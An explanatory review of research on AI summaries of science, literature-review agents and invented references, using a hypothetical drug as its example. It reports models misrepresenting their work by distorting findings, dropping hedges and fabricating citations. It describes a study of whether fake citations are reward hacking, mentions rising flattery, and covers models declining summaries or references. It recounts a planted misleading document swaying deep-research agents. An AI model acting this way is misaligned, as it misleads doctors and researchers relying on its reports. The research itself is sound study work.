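*Sci-Surf* (2026) describes a tool that turns papers into blog-style digests. In 1,000 digests, a checking model found an average of 0.22 critical errors per digest when Gemini 2.5 Flash had written them, and more than two with two Qwen models. The checker agreed only moderately with human readers. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), annotators scored 51 summaries of clinical trials from one to three on several kinds of faithfulness. The lowest average, 1.55, was for unsupported claims, and numerical results were often imprecise or wrong. Summaries for patients were about as faithful as those for other audiences.

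Models also often drop hedges. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, marked 9,184 expressions of certainty or doubt in 1,200 clinical documents, then had three models summarise the documents for other clinicians or rewrite them for patients. Without special instructions, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned about two in five statements into definite ones, for example by writing "pneumonia" for "possible pneumonia". These were hospital notes and the models were mostly small, fast ones, so the rates may not carry over to research papers. Peters and Chin-Yee found the same direction of error.

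These studies don't show whether the bias has shrunk, because none of them repeats the 2025 coding on newer models. They do show that models from 2025 and 2026 still drop hedges and add unsupported claims. The rates for LLaMA 3.3 or DeepSeek can't be assumed to apply to the chatbots people use today.

### Why summaries drift towards broader claims

One proposed cause is that scientists also overgeneralise, and models trained on their papers may pick up the habit. Medical abstracts also often contain "spin", wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, cite an estimate that about 60% of abstracts contain spin when a trial's main result was not statistically significant. They gave 22 models 30 such abstracts from cancer trials, both with the spin and with it edited out, and asked them to rate the treatment's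 benefit from 0 to 10. The models' ratings were 3.38 points higher on average when the abstract contained spin, compared with 0.71 points higher for human experts. The spin also carried over into the models' plain-language summaries.

Training text may be getting less cautious as well. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words became 22.8% rarer in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use. But copying the source cannot explain why a model generalizes claims that the abstract restricts, and copying how scientists write in general does not explain why newer models did worse than older ones.

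A second proposed cause is the later stage of training, in which the model learns to produce the kind of answers people prefer. If people prefer confident, widely applicable answers, the model will learn to drop qualifications. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, offer the best evidence that training on preferences can distort summaries. They wrote 940 pairs of short reports. The two reports in each pair differed only in their central claim, which fitted the model's training in one and conflicted with it in the other. They then measured how much more often summaries reported the fitting claim as written than the conflicting one. For Tulu-3 70B, an open model, the gap was 4.2 percentage points after training on example answers and 31.2 points after training on preferred and rejected answers. On safety-related topics, 46.9% of the later version's summaries of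 conflicting reports stated the opposite of the source without noting the change.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an even larger gap of 32.3 points, but on those topics it mostly failed by declining to summarise, which a reader would notice. The reports were artificial and many contained misinformation, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of why a model would broaden an ordinary finding.

The evidence on what people prefer does not fit this theory well. When Peters and colleagues asked how best to report a statistically significant result, 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the bare generic. Perhaps people who compare whole answers reward confident wording that they would reject if asked about it directly. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its answers, giving as reasons that it was confident and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek mostly chose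 "this study suggests", as the humans did, but the earlier DeepSeek model had been among the worst at overgeneralising, so a model's survey answers are a poor guide to what it writes.

Length limits explain why summaries lose samples and numbers, but not why they change tense, because "is effective" takes as many words as "was effective". Liu and colleagues found that human summaries were more faithful than the models' summaries, even though they were shorter relative to the source. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) tested the effect of length directly by removing a 100-word cap, and the scores did not recover. However, that experiment used groups of service documents rather than single papers, and one of its two measures was word overlap with a reference text, which can penalise longer summaries.

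### Whether instructions help

Models can often recognize a weak claim when someone asks about it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that models rated the strength of evidence in cancer papers much as experts did, with GPT-5 slightly stricter and two Gemini models slightly more lenient. In Yun and colleagues' experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could tell whether an abstract contained spin 97% of the time, but was still more swayed by spin than the experts. Models seem to be weaker at using that judgement while doing another task.

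Telling a model explicitly which judgement to make works better than asking it in general to be accurate. When Yun and colleagues told models to look for spin first and then rate the treatment, the effect of spin fell from 3.38 points to 1.14. The improvement was smaller on a larger set of abstracts from other fields. Du and colleagues found that telling models to preserve uncertain statements and not make them definite was not enough to prevent distortion. Asking for more reasoning in general can backfire. When Zahraei and colleagues had Llama-3.1 70B reason before summarising, its gap between fitting and conflicting claims grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points.

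Utrecht University's announcement passes on the advice to ask for reporting in the past tense and, for programmers, to lower the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized claim were 76% lower at temperature zero than at 0.7, but they did not test a past-tense instruction. Ordinary chat apps rarely offer the temperature setting. None of these experiments isolated the effect of telling a model to keep the sample, the duration and the raw numbers. For the relvanol trial, such an instruction should produce something like "42 of 200 patients on the drug fell, compared with 60 of 200 on placebo", which a reader can check against the paper in seconds.

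## What a model's literature review selects and leaves out

Unlike a summary of one paper, a literature review can leave out whole papers, and a reader can't tell from the text that they exist. Suppose five trials have tested relvanol. The two most cited trials found fewer falls among patients who took it, and the other three found no effect. A review that covers only the first two may get every detail right and still mislead a doctor about whether the drug prevents falls.

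### From question to references

The makers of two purpose-built systems have published enough detail to show where papers drop out. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that answers scientific questions from a store of 45 million open-access papers. *Nature* published the work in February 2026 (Ai2, *Now in Nature*, 2026). *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) introduces PaperQA2, an agent that can search again when its first search finds too little.

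Both systems turn the question into search keywords. A trial report that calls relvanol by an early code name may not match them.

OpenScholar then retrieves the 100 passages in its store closest in meaning to the question, the top ten results from a web search of academic sites and, for each keyword, the ten most cited matching papers. It gets only the abstract of any paywalled paper it finds on the web. PaperQA2 starts with about a dozen candidates and skips any paper whose full text it cannot obtain. This step can leave out a good trial because it is new or paywalled.

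The systems then rank the passages. OpenScholar scores each passage for relevance and adds credit for citations, so popularity counts a second time. PaperQA2 has a language model summarise the 30 closest passages and rate the relevance of each. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out that similarity search matches what a paper mentions, regardless of what it concludes. Trials for and against relvanol therefore get similar scores. The search doesn't penalise the contrary trials, but it doesn't ensure that any are included.

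Few passages reach the drafting step. In the tests, OpenScholar's writing model received ten passages for a question that spanned several papers, and PaperQA2's received five or fifteen summaries. One reason for these limits is that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, wrote less correct answers with less accurate citations when Asai and colleagues gave it more than ten passages.

The draft can also omit evidence that is in the model's input. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) constructs an example from a passage about inflammation in ageing mice. The researchers deleted the two main findings and left a remark that the search had mostly returned something else, and the passage still reads plausibly. OpenScholar tries to prevent such gaps by having the model criticise its own draft and search again for anything that seems to be missing. Finally, it adds references to claims that lack them, but only from passages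 it has already retrieved. This last step may improve the support for the review's claims, but it cannot restore a trial that was lost earlier.

### How experts compared the results with human work

Asai and colleagues had 16 scientists compare OpenScholar's answers to 108 questions with answers by PhD students and postdocs, who spent about an hour on each. The scientists preferred OpenScholar's answer 51% of the time when it ran on its own small model and 70% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o. They preferred the answer from GPT-4o without retrieval only 32% of the time.

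OpenScholar's main advantage was coverage. Its answers were at least twice as long as the human ones, but length doesn't explain the experts' ratings. When the researchers cut 50 of the GPT-4o version's answers to about 330 words, experts still preferred them to the human answers or called a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 77% at full length.

The scientists spent about five minutes on each comparison, long enough to see how much an answer covers but not to find out what it omits. Some still complained that OpenScholar cited outdated papers or left out more representative ones. An hour's work by a postdoc is also a much lower standard than a published review. OpenScholar's developers say such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature (Nature Asia, 2026).

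Skarlinski and colleagues tested PaperQA2 on 248 multiple-choice questions they had written, each with its answer in the body of a recent paper but not in the abstract. Nine people who had or were working towards a PhD in biology or a related science could use any source except AI tools, and had about a week. PaperQA2, running mainly on GPT-4 Turbo, was right on 85.2% of the questions it answered, compared with 73.8% for the humans. It declined to answer more often, so its score over all questions was 66.0%, about level with the humans' 67.7%. This shows that an agent can find an obscure fact about as well as a specialist can. The test did not measure whether it can find every relevant trial, as a reviewer must.

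### How much of the literature agents find

*DRBench Pro* (2026) distinguishes whether a report's claims have support from whether the report leaves out relevant information. Two evaluations from 2026 measured how much is left out. One of them, *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), gave seven deep research agents the topics of 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models. The best agent, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9% of the 3,815 papers that the experts had cited. Gemini found 15.2%, Grok 12.8% and the other four less than 7% each. The best result rose to 25.1% when the test was repeated with three current agents, mainly because they listed more papers. Some of the missing papers probably matter little, and 100% is not a realistic target because two experts would also cite different papers. But an agent that misses three-quarters of the papers is probably missing some important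 ones.

A review can reach the right conclusion without citing every paper, so Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) tested the conclusions AI systems reach in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*. They gave eight models and agents the questions from 268 recent Cochrane systematic reviews, which are a standard reference in medicine. They blocked access to the review behind each question and split the answers into single facts. The answers covered between 17% and 41% of the facts in the reviewers' conclusions. When the agents could also open the Cochrane reviews, the best figure rose only to 48%. Depending on the system, 45% to 84% of answers contained at least one fact that contradicted the review.

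The best of the eight agents scored 0.34 out of 1 on the combined measure of correctness and coverage without access to the reviews, and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.41. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95, so the scoring method doesn't seem to explain the agents' low scores. OpenEvidence, a tool many American doctors use, covered 54% of the facts, and Google's AI Overviews covered 37%, though both could look up the answer.

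Zhang and colleagues call search the main bottleneck, but Jung and colleagues found that agents failed more often when combining the evidence. Of the 20 agent logs they read, 18 showed failures at that stage, such as overstating very uncertain results, and six showed failures in finding or choosing sources. The tasks explain much of the difference. An agent must find many papers to reproduce a survey's reference list, but it can misjudge a treatment even when it has the right trials.

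### Contrary evidence

An agent that finds a favourable trial first may search for more like it and stop before it reaches the others. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measured this kind of bias by fixing the pool of documents in advance and scoring each from −1 to 1 for the direction of its evidence. With *N* documents and scores *Y*, the pool as a whole supports

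*θ* = (*Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + … + *Y*ₙ)/*N*, with *n* = *N*,

and the bias is the gap between *θ* and the average over the documents the agent read. If a trial with fewer falls scores 1 and a trial with no effect scores 0, the five relvanol trials average 0.4. An agent that read only the two favourable ones would get 1.

On 200 questions from systematic reviews, the researchers changed only the order of the documents, putting either the supporting or the opposing evidence first. The average score of the documents the agent read moved by 0.24. The researchers devised a correction that predicts every document's score in advance and then adjusts for how likely the agent was to pick each document it read. It reduced the effect of order by 39%, but the average error by only 9%. It also requires the whole pool of documents and the agent's selection probabilities, which a reader of the finished review does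 not have. The models were small and made only four searches per question, so stronger agents may do better.

A model may endorse a false conclusion even when it reads sources on both sides. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several agents, including Gemini Deep Research, and found that planting one misleading document raised the average share of reports that endorsed a false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%.

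Agents can look for disagreement between papers when asked. Skarlinski and colleagues had a version of PaperQA2 check the claims in 93 biology papers against the rest of the literature, and it reported an average of 2.34 contradictions per paper. Experts who saw its reasoning agreed with 70% of a sample of those contradictions. Experts who judged the same passages without seeing its reasoning agreed with it on only 60% of claims, and with one another on 76%. The tool is useful for finding papers that a person should read, but less reliable for judging whether they conflict.

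### Retracted papers

A journal retracts a paper when it no longer stands behind the findings, but copies remain in the collections that AI systems search. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) looked for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, the collection used for OpenScholar's store, and estimates that it contains about a third of them. In health and biology, the share was 48%. For 79% of a sample of those papers, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

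Models seldom supply the missing warning from memory. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three offline models about 161 high-profile retracted articles, and each wrongly denied the retraction in more than 80% of cases. False alarms were very rare, with 28 among 34,070 sound articles when the models saw titles and abstracts. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers. It proposes a score for AI research systems:

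*R* = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning)/(all papers cited as support).

Retractions are so rare that a system citing broadly would often score about 0.998. The score is therefore informative only on topics where retractions are common. None of these studies counted retracted papers in finished reviews by current agents.

People also cite retracted papers. Of 397 retracted papers in the first study, 53% were cited at least once by a work published a year or more after the retraction. But the catalogue OpenAlex correctly flagged 392 of the 397 as retracted, so an agent that looked up each reference there before citing it would avoid most of these citations.

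### Different models choose the same papers

Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, tested whether each model has its own blind spots, in which case a second model could fill in what the first left out. They collected 120 papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training one model to imitate another. Each of 11 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote 120 short reviews or position pieces. For each piece, the model saw 30 papers drawn at random and could cite at most ten. The titles and abstracts were real, but the researchers invented the authors, shuffled the years and hid the journals and citation counts. Search rankings and prestige therefore could not explain which papers the models cited.

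The 12 most cited papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of the citations, depending on the model, compared with the 15.6% they would have received with random choices. Each paper appeared about 30 times, yet every model had between 2 and 20 papers it never cited. The models also favoured much the same papers, with an average correlation of 0.65 between their preferences, and models from different companies agreed nearly as much as models from the same company. They tended to choose core methods and theory over applied work. Even with the best mixture of models, about 55% of the excess overlap between reference lists remained, compared with 60% for the least concentrated model alone.

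Eight human experts did 53 of the same tasks, with one person doing 41 of them. Their combined choices were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. It is odd for experts to show no consistent view of which papers matter, though the result does make the models look narrow. The comparison is good evidence that the models share a preference these experts lacked, but weak evidence that the preference is bad.

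The researchers then ran 12 rounds with eight of the models, adding each round's 120 machine-written papers to the pool. By the last round, real papers made up one-twelfth of the pool and received 15.6% of citations, down from 100%. But the models cited 63% of the real papers they were shown, up from 33%. Each list had fewer other real papers to choose from, so the same preference favoured each real paper more strongly. The models agreed much less about the machine-written papers, with a correlation of 0.20. In this experiment, being cited did not make a paper more likely to appear again. It would in a system that ranks by citations, as OpenScholar partly does, so the narrowing could be worse there.

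### Human reviewers as the alternative

The case for AI reviews in *Automating the practice of science* is that a person can integrate perhaps a few hundred articles, and their expertise and biases heavily influence which ones, whereas a language model could cover thousands or even millions in many languages. Current systems fall far short of this. PaperQA2 used an average of 14.5 papers per question, fewer than many human reviewers read.

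Speed is a more convincing advantage. PaperQA2 wrote referenced articles about genes in about eight minutes and for $4.48 each. Cochrane re-evaluates the literature every two years, while an agent could repeat a search every month and alert the reviewers to new trials. This use depends less on the agent's judgement, because people still decide what the trials mean.

Human selection can be just as lopsided. In the β amyloid literature that Greenberg studied, authors almost ignored the six papers that weakened the claim. An AI review that ranks papers by citations would tend to repeat that bias. A review that searched for contrary results might have found the six papers, which were in a public database.

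Human reviewers differ from one another, so a second reviewer may notice what the first ignored. A second model is less likely to do so if the result on knowledge distillation holds in other fields. But the narrowing also depended on the limit of ten references. In trial runs without that limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices looked no more concentrated than chance. Longer reference lists might include papers that would otherwise be neglected, although a doctor with 27 references would still have to decide which to read.

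## How and how often models invent references

The review systems in the last section chose from real papers. A model without retrieval must write each reference from what it learned in training, so some of the works it cites do not exist.

### How a model writes a reference from memory

Suppose the family doctor asks a chatbot without web search for a trial showing that relvanol reduces falls. The chatbot's language model writes the answer in small pieces, each a word or part of a word, and picks each piece from the likely continuations of the text so far. It might start with the surname "Larsen", which is common among authors who study falls, and continue with names that often appear beside it. The title follows a common pattern in the field, such as "Effect of relvanol on falls in older adults: a randomised trial". The likely next pieces are the name of a geriatrics journal, a recent year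 and page numbers with the usual number of digits. Each piece is plausible given the earlier ones, but the model never checks whether the whole reference exists.

The same process produces a correct reference if the training text contained it often enough. The chance of reproducing a reference is the product of the chances of getting each part right, given the parts before it:

*P*(reference) = *P*(authors) × *P*(title | authors) × *P*(journal | authors, title) × …

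If a reference has six parts and the model has a 99% chance of getting each one right, it gets the whole reference right 94% of the time. At 60% per part, it does so only 5% of the time. A famous paper's reference may appear thousands of times in the training text and an obscure paper's only once or twice, so models are most likely to get references to rarely cited works wrong. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites a study in which accuracy rose with the logarithm of a paper's citation count, so each tenfold increase in citations added about the same amount of accuracy.

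Many faulty references are partly right. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to supply a missing reference in passages from biomedical papers. When the title and identifier belonged to a real paper, the journal was correct 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list was correct only 51.7% of the time. The models typically got the first author right and invented the others, perhaps because people who mention a paper in running text name only its first author. Identifiers are strings of digits with no pattern to guess from, and one model gave the exact title of a study of cardiovascular fat tissue with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

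Naddaf and Quill report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, learned that a dental journal had cited him for a work he did not recognize. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published.

Human misprints spread because authors copy one another's reference lists, whereas models mostly invent something new each time. Topaz and colleagues took 50 of their 69 passages from published papers, at points where the paper cited an invented reference. The models rarely reproduced that reference. Their titles had an average similarity of 0.34 to the invented title, on a scale from 0 to 1, and their identifiers matched in 0.1% of cases.

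### Whether training rewards invented references

Weak memory explains why a model gets an obscure reference wrong, but not why it gives one instead of declining. One explanation, from Kalai and colleagues, is that standard training and tests reward confident guessing. If a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, higher than the 0 for declining. If a wrong answer scored −1, the same guess would have an expected score of 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90, and declining would be better.

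In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tests a more specific version of this idea. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. An invented citation looks as good as a real one to an evaluator who doesn't look it up, so training on evaluators' preferences could push models towards inventing citations. If so, making models larger would not be enough to solve the problem.

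Naboulsi wrote 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine to separate this explanation from plain ignorance. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned obscure but real works with 2 to 49 citations, and a third had no correct citation. Naboulsi compared versions of the same open models saved at successive stages of training: the base model, which had learned only to predict text, then the versions after training on example answers and after training on preferences or other rewards. Twelve versions answered every question under four sets of instructions. A model that invents references only because it lacks the right one should behave similarly on the last two kinds of question. Naboulsi predicted in advance that, if training rewards invention, the rate of invention would rise most steeply for the obscure works.

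For obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones. The share rose about as steeply for well-known works, so the prediction of a steeper rise for obscure works failed. It failed again when Naboulsi added three more model versions, which gave the experiment a better chance of detecting the predicted effect.

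Most of the rise had happened by the end of training on example answers, before any training on preferences. This fits poorly with the reward-hacking explanation, although the examples may have taught the models that good answers contain citations. Zahraei and colleagues found that in Tulu-3 70B, which Naboulsi also used, distorted summaries appeared mostly after preference training, so invented references and distorted summaries may have different causes.

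Changing the instructions produced the clearest result. In the models trained to answer questions, the share of answers with an invented citation rose from 34.2% to 73.7% when Naboulsi asked for at least two citations. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it to only about 45%. The three original base models invented less when asked for citations, but they seldom cited anything under any instructions. In a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, the share rose from 47.8% to 71.7%.

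Commercial systems may react similarly. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) generated 36 documents with Gemini 3, two versions of ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written without such requirements more often contained unsupported claims. The sample is small, but it gives no reason to think that demanding more citations makes a model's answer better founded.

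Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". A simple scoring program that used only surface features of the citations scored the final version of a model higher than its base version 86% of the time, almost entirely because the final version cited more. A reward based on the number of citations would therefore favour the models that invent more, but the experiment doesn't show that any developer used such a reward. A simpler explanation is that a model that has learned to follow instructions will supply two citations when asked for two, whether or not it has real ones. This fits the early rise as well. To decide between the two explanations, someone would have to change the reward during training and compare the resulting models.

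The differences in this study are more reliable than the rates. A language model with web search did much of the checking, and about one in five of the citations it labeled as invented were real or impossible to verify. The models tested were also fairly small by current standards, and none was a closed commercial model.

### Rates without web search

Topaz and colleagues asked each model for the title, authors, journal, year and identifier of the missing reference, and counted a reference as invented if its title matched nothing in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. Across 24,518 responses, the rate was 55.4%. It ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. For the five models released in 2026, it was 35.3%.

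Model size explains part of the range. When a developer had supplied models of different sizes, the smallest gave the fewest references to real papers with a working identifier. Llama 4 Scout gave such references in 2.2% of responses, and the larger Llama 4 Maverick did so in 36.5%.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate partly because it declined 52.1% of requests, responding that it could not supply reliable details. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, rarely declined. The table shows what a user would get from 100 requests to each model.

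| Per 100 requests | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 52.1 | fewer than 3 |
| Invented reference | 10.2 | 13.0 |
| Reference with a real paper's title | 37.7 | at least 84 |
| Invented, as a share of references given | 21.3% | about 13% |

The last row gives invented references as a share of requests answered, which for Opus 4.8 is 10.2/(100 − 52.1) = 21.3%. Opus 4.8 is the safer model by the first measure, but a reference it gives is more likely to be invented than one from Sonnet 4.5. Per 100 requests, Opus 4.8 gave about three fewer invented references than Sonnet 4.5 and at least 46 fewer real ones.

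Those refusals may have been reasonable, because Topaz and colleagues had asked for complete details and only 19.9% of Sonnet 4.5's responses were correct in every field. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on that measure, at 54.6%. The test did not check whether a real paper supported the passage.

Refusals would be more useful if models declined mainly when they were about to invent something. Naboulsi found some sign that this is possible in one small model, where a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity distinguished invented from real citations with a score of 0.886 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A general test for true and false statements did not work on citations at all. Detecting a signal is also easier than getting the model to decline in response to it.

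Rates in legal writing have been lower but have not fallen steadily. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or its name did not match the volume and page given. The rate was around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release in 2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

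Obscure cases don't explain that last increase. GPT-3.5 cited mostly landmark cases, while the GPT-4o models, which had the lowest rates, cited the least well-known ones. A more capable model can evidently cite more obscure works and still invent less, so the risk for rarely cited works depends on the model.

Newer models also put more citations in each document, which matters to anyone checking a whole one. The test produced more than 8,000 citations, or about 11 per document. If errors were independent, a document with 11 citations would contain at least one invented citation 96% of the time at the GPT-3.5 rate, 13% at the GPT-4o rate and 53% at the GPT-5.1 rate. With 22 citations, the GPT-5.1 figure would be 78%. Errors probably cluster in some documents, which would lower these figures.

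Studies disagree partly because they count different things. Naboulsi counted answers with at least one invented citation, while Liu and colleagues counted individual citations. Naboulsi's method usually gives the higher figure when answers contain several citations, because one invented citation is enough to count the whole answer. Definitions also differ, and Topaz and colleagues counted a reference with a real title as real even if its coauthors were invented. They also required a reference for one particular sentence, whereas a model drafting a legal document can pick cases it reproduces well. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in existing papers to estimate the rate in published work, which the other studies don't measure.

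### What web search changes

With web search, a model can copy a reference from a page instead of composing one. Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a complete bibliographic entry for each. The models searched the web for 97.4% of the entries. They got 83.6% of the fields right. The most common fault was a missing field, at 10.1%, and only 1.8% of fields contained invented content. But each entry had nine fields, and an error in any of them made the entry incorrect, so only 50.9% of entries were entirely correct.

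This test was easier than Topaz and colleagues' test because the models already had the title of a real paper. Accuracy still depended on how well known the paper was. The models got 92.7% of the fields right for highly cited papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Accuracy fell most for page numbers, from 93.2% for highly cited papers to 41.4% for recent ones.

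Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. Their evidence is good for highly cited papers, since GPT-5 skipped the search for some of them and still got about 85% of the fields right. For the newest papers, though, search engines may have had little to find. Better search seems to help, as Gemini got 83.4% of the fields right on recent papers, compared with 54.7% for Claude.

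Models with search also invent web addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten models and agents gave in answers to research questions. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of the links did not work. The researchers looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An archived copy showed that the page had once existed, and they classed addresses without one as invented. Invented addresses made up 3.0% to 13.3% of all links.

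The archive is incomplete, so some of the addresses counted as invented may have belonged to real pages that it never saved. Even when an address is invented, the cited work may exist elsewhere on the web. In either case, a doctor who clicks the link won't find the work there.

Together, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of the addresses they gave, compared with 4.8% for ordinary models with search. But the two agents differed widely. Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave 113 links per question and invented 13.3% of them, or about 15 per report. OpenAI's gave 41 and invented 3.5%, or one or two per report. Only the two Claude models had lower rates than OpenAI's agent. Rao and colleagues suspect that some agents blend patterns from addresses they have retrieved, while others may be restricted to pages they actually visited. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's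 agent led to pages that had once existed, which readers can often recover from the archive.

In a second set of questions, the rate of dead links varied by field. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. Most of these failures are avoidable. When the researchers gave three models a tool for testing links before answering, fewer than 1% of the links in the final answers were confirmed dead.

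A search tool doesn't help every model. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on questions about Thai law. Without a search tool, only five of the open models recalled any Thai law. With one, 27 models scored higher and six scored lower. The scores cover the legal answer as a whole, so they don't show how many citations were invented. In a related experiment with 13 models, those that did not use the search tool gained nothing from a better database. Thai statutes are an easy case for search, because the database held every dated version of every section, and no search engine covers the scientific literature that completely.

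A search can also return a record of a work that does not exist. Google Scholar creates records marked "[CITATION]" for works it has found only in reference lists. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, found that papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, cited a non-existent article that has such a record. A model that found the record could cite the article without inventing anything.

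### Whether invented references are a thing of the past

On 28 November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), a weekly list of links about research integrity, ran the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". The headline is probably based on a Stanford University study that Губайловский covered in the Russian magazine TechInsider, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"). According to the article, the researchers tested how known weaknesses of language models had changed over time. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. The newest models almost never cited nonexistent works, but three weaknesses, including flattery, had grown worse.

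In Topaz and colleagues' test, the models released in 2026 also did better than the average for all 26, but their rate was still 35.3%. The newest model in that test dates from May, and none could search the web. Models released since then may well have improved a great deal. An improvement from better recall or more searching would give users more real references, but a model could also reach a rate near zero by declining most requests.

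The headline is broader than the finding, which covered only the newest models. Many people use older or smaller models, sometimes without search. In the biomedical test, OpenAI's open models, which anyone can download and run, invented 78.6% and 89.2% of the references requested.

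## How many invented references reach the published literature

Authors and editors catch some of the references that models invent before publication, so the published rate should be lower than the rates in controlled tests, but it is harder to measure. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, ran 5,514 references from 50 surveys of AI research through an automated checker, which failed to find 17% of them. In 78.5% of those cases, the likely cause was text garbled during extraction from a PDF. Only 48 references, fewer than 1% of the total, resembled nothing in the databases.

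Two much larger audits appeared in May 2026. One estimates that there were 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, in one month. The other found 4,046 in the same archive across just over three years.

### Counting the excess since ChatGPT

Yin and colleagues checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv (a preprint server for biology), SSRN (a repository for the social sciences and law), and a random 10% of recent papers in PubMed Central.

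They first searched for each title in two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then set aside references to news stories, reports and other non-academic sources, and corrected titles that software had extracted badly. This left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found the work itself or at least three other papers that seemed to cite it.

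Some real works fail all of these checks, for instance because no database lists them. Yin and colleagues therefore didn't treat every unmatched reference as invented. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they took that level as the ordinary error rate and counted only the excess. If *u*ₜ is the unmatched share in month *t* and *u*₀ is the share in November 2022, the invented share is roughly

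*ε*ₜ = *u*ₜ − *u*₀,

and multiplying it by the month's total number of references gives the number invented. The full calculation also allows for changes in which journals authors cite. The table shows the results for August 2025, the last month of data.

| Collection | Invented share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
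| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The audit's best-known figure, 146,932 invented references in 2025, is partly a forecast. Yin and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the monthly numbers and used it to fill in the rest of the year. They call the total conservative because their method counts any reference with a real title as genuine, even if the authors are made up. The forecast is less conservative, since it assumes growth continued at the same pace.

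At these rates, about one in 370 references in PubMed Central is invented. By comparison, Baethge and Jergas found that roughly one in six quotations in medical papers was inaccurate.

### Who cites invented works and who gets the credit

In most affected papers, only a small share of the references are invented, so these totals do not come from just a few papers full of them. On arXiv, the proportion of papers in which up to 10% of references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the proportion in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points.

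Less experienced researchers cite invented works more often. Yin and colleagues compared papers with invented references to others from the same field and month, looking at each paper's last author, who is often the most senior. Before 2023, the last authors on papers with invented references had published about 62% fewer papers on arXiv and bioRxiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. By 2025 their output had largely caught up. People working alone or in small teams also cited invented works more often, perhaps because fewer coauthors read the reference list.

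Names in invented references were 22.2% less likely to match a published researcher than names in real ones. When a name did match, the researcher had on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references. Male names were also 6.4 percentage points more common in the invented references.

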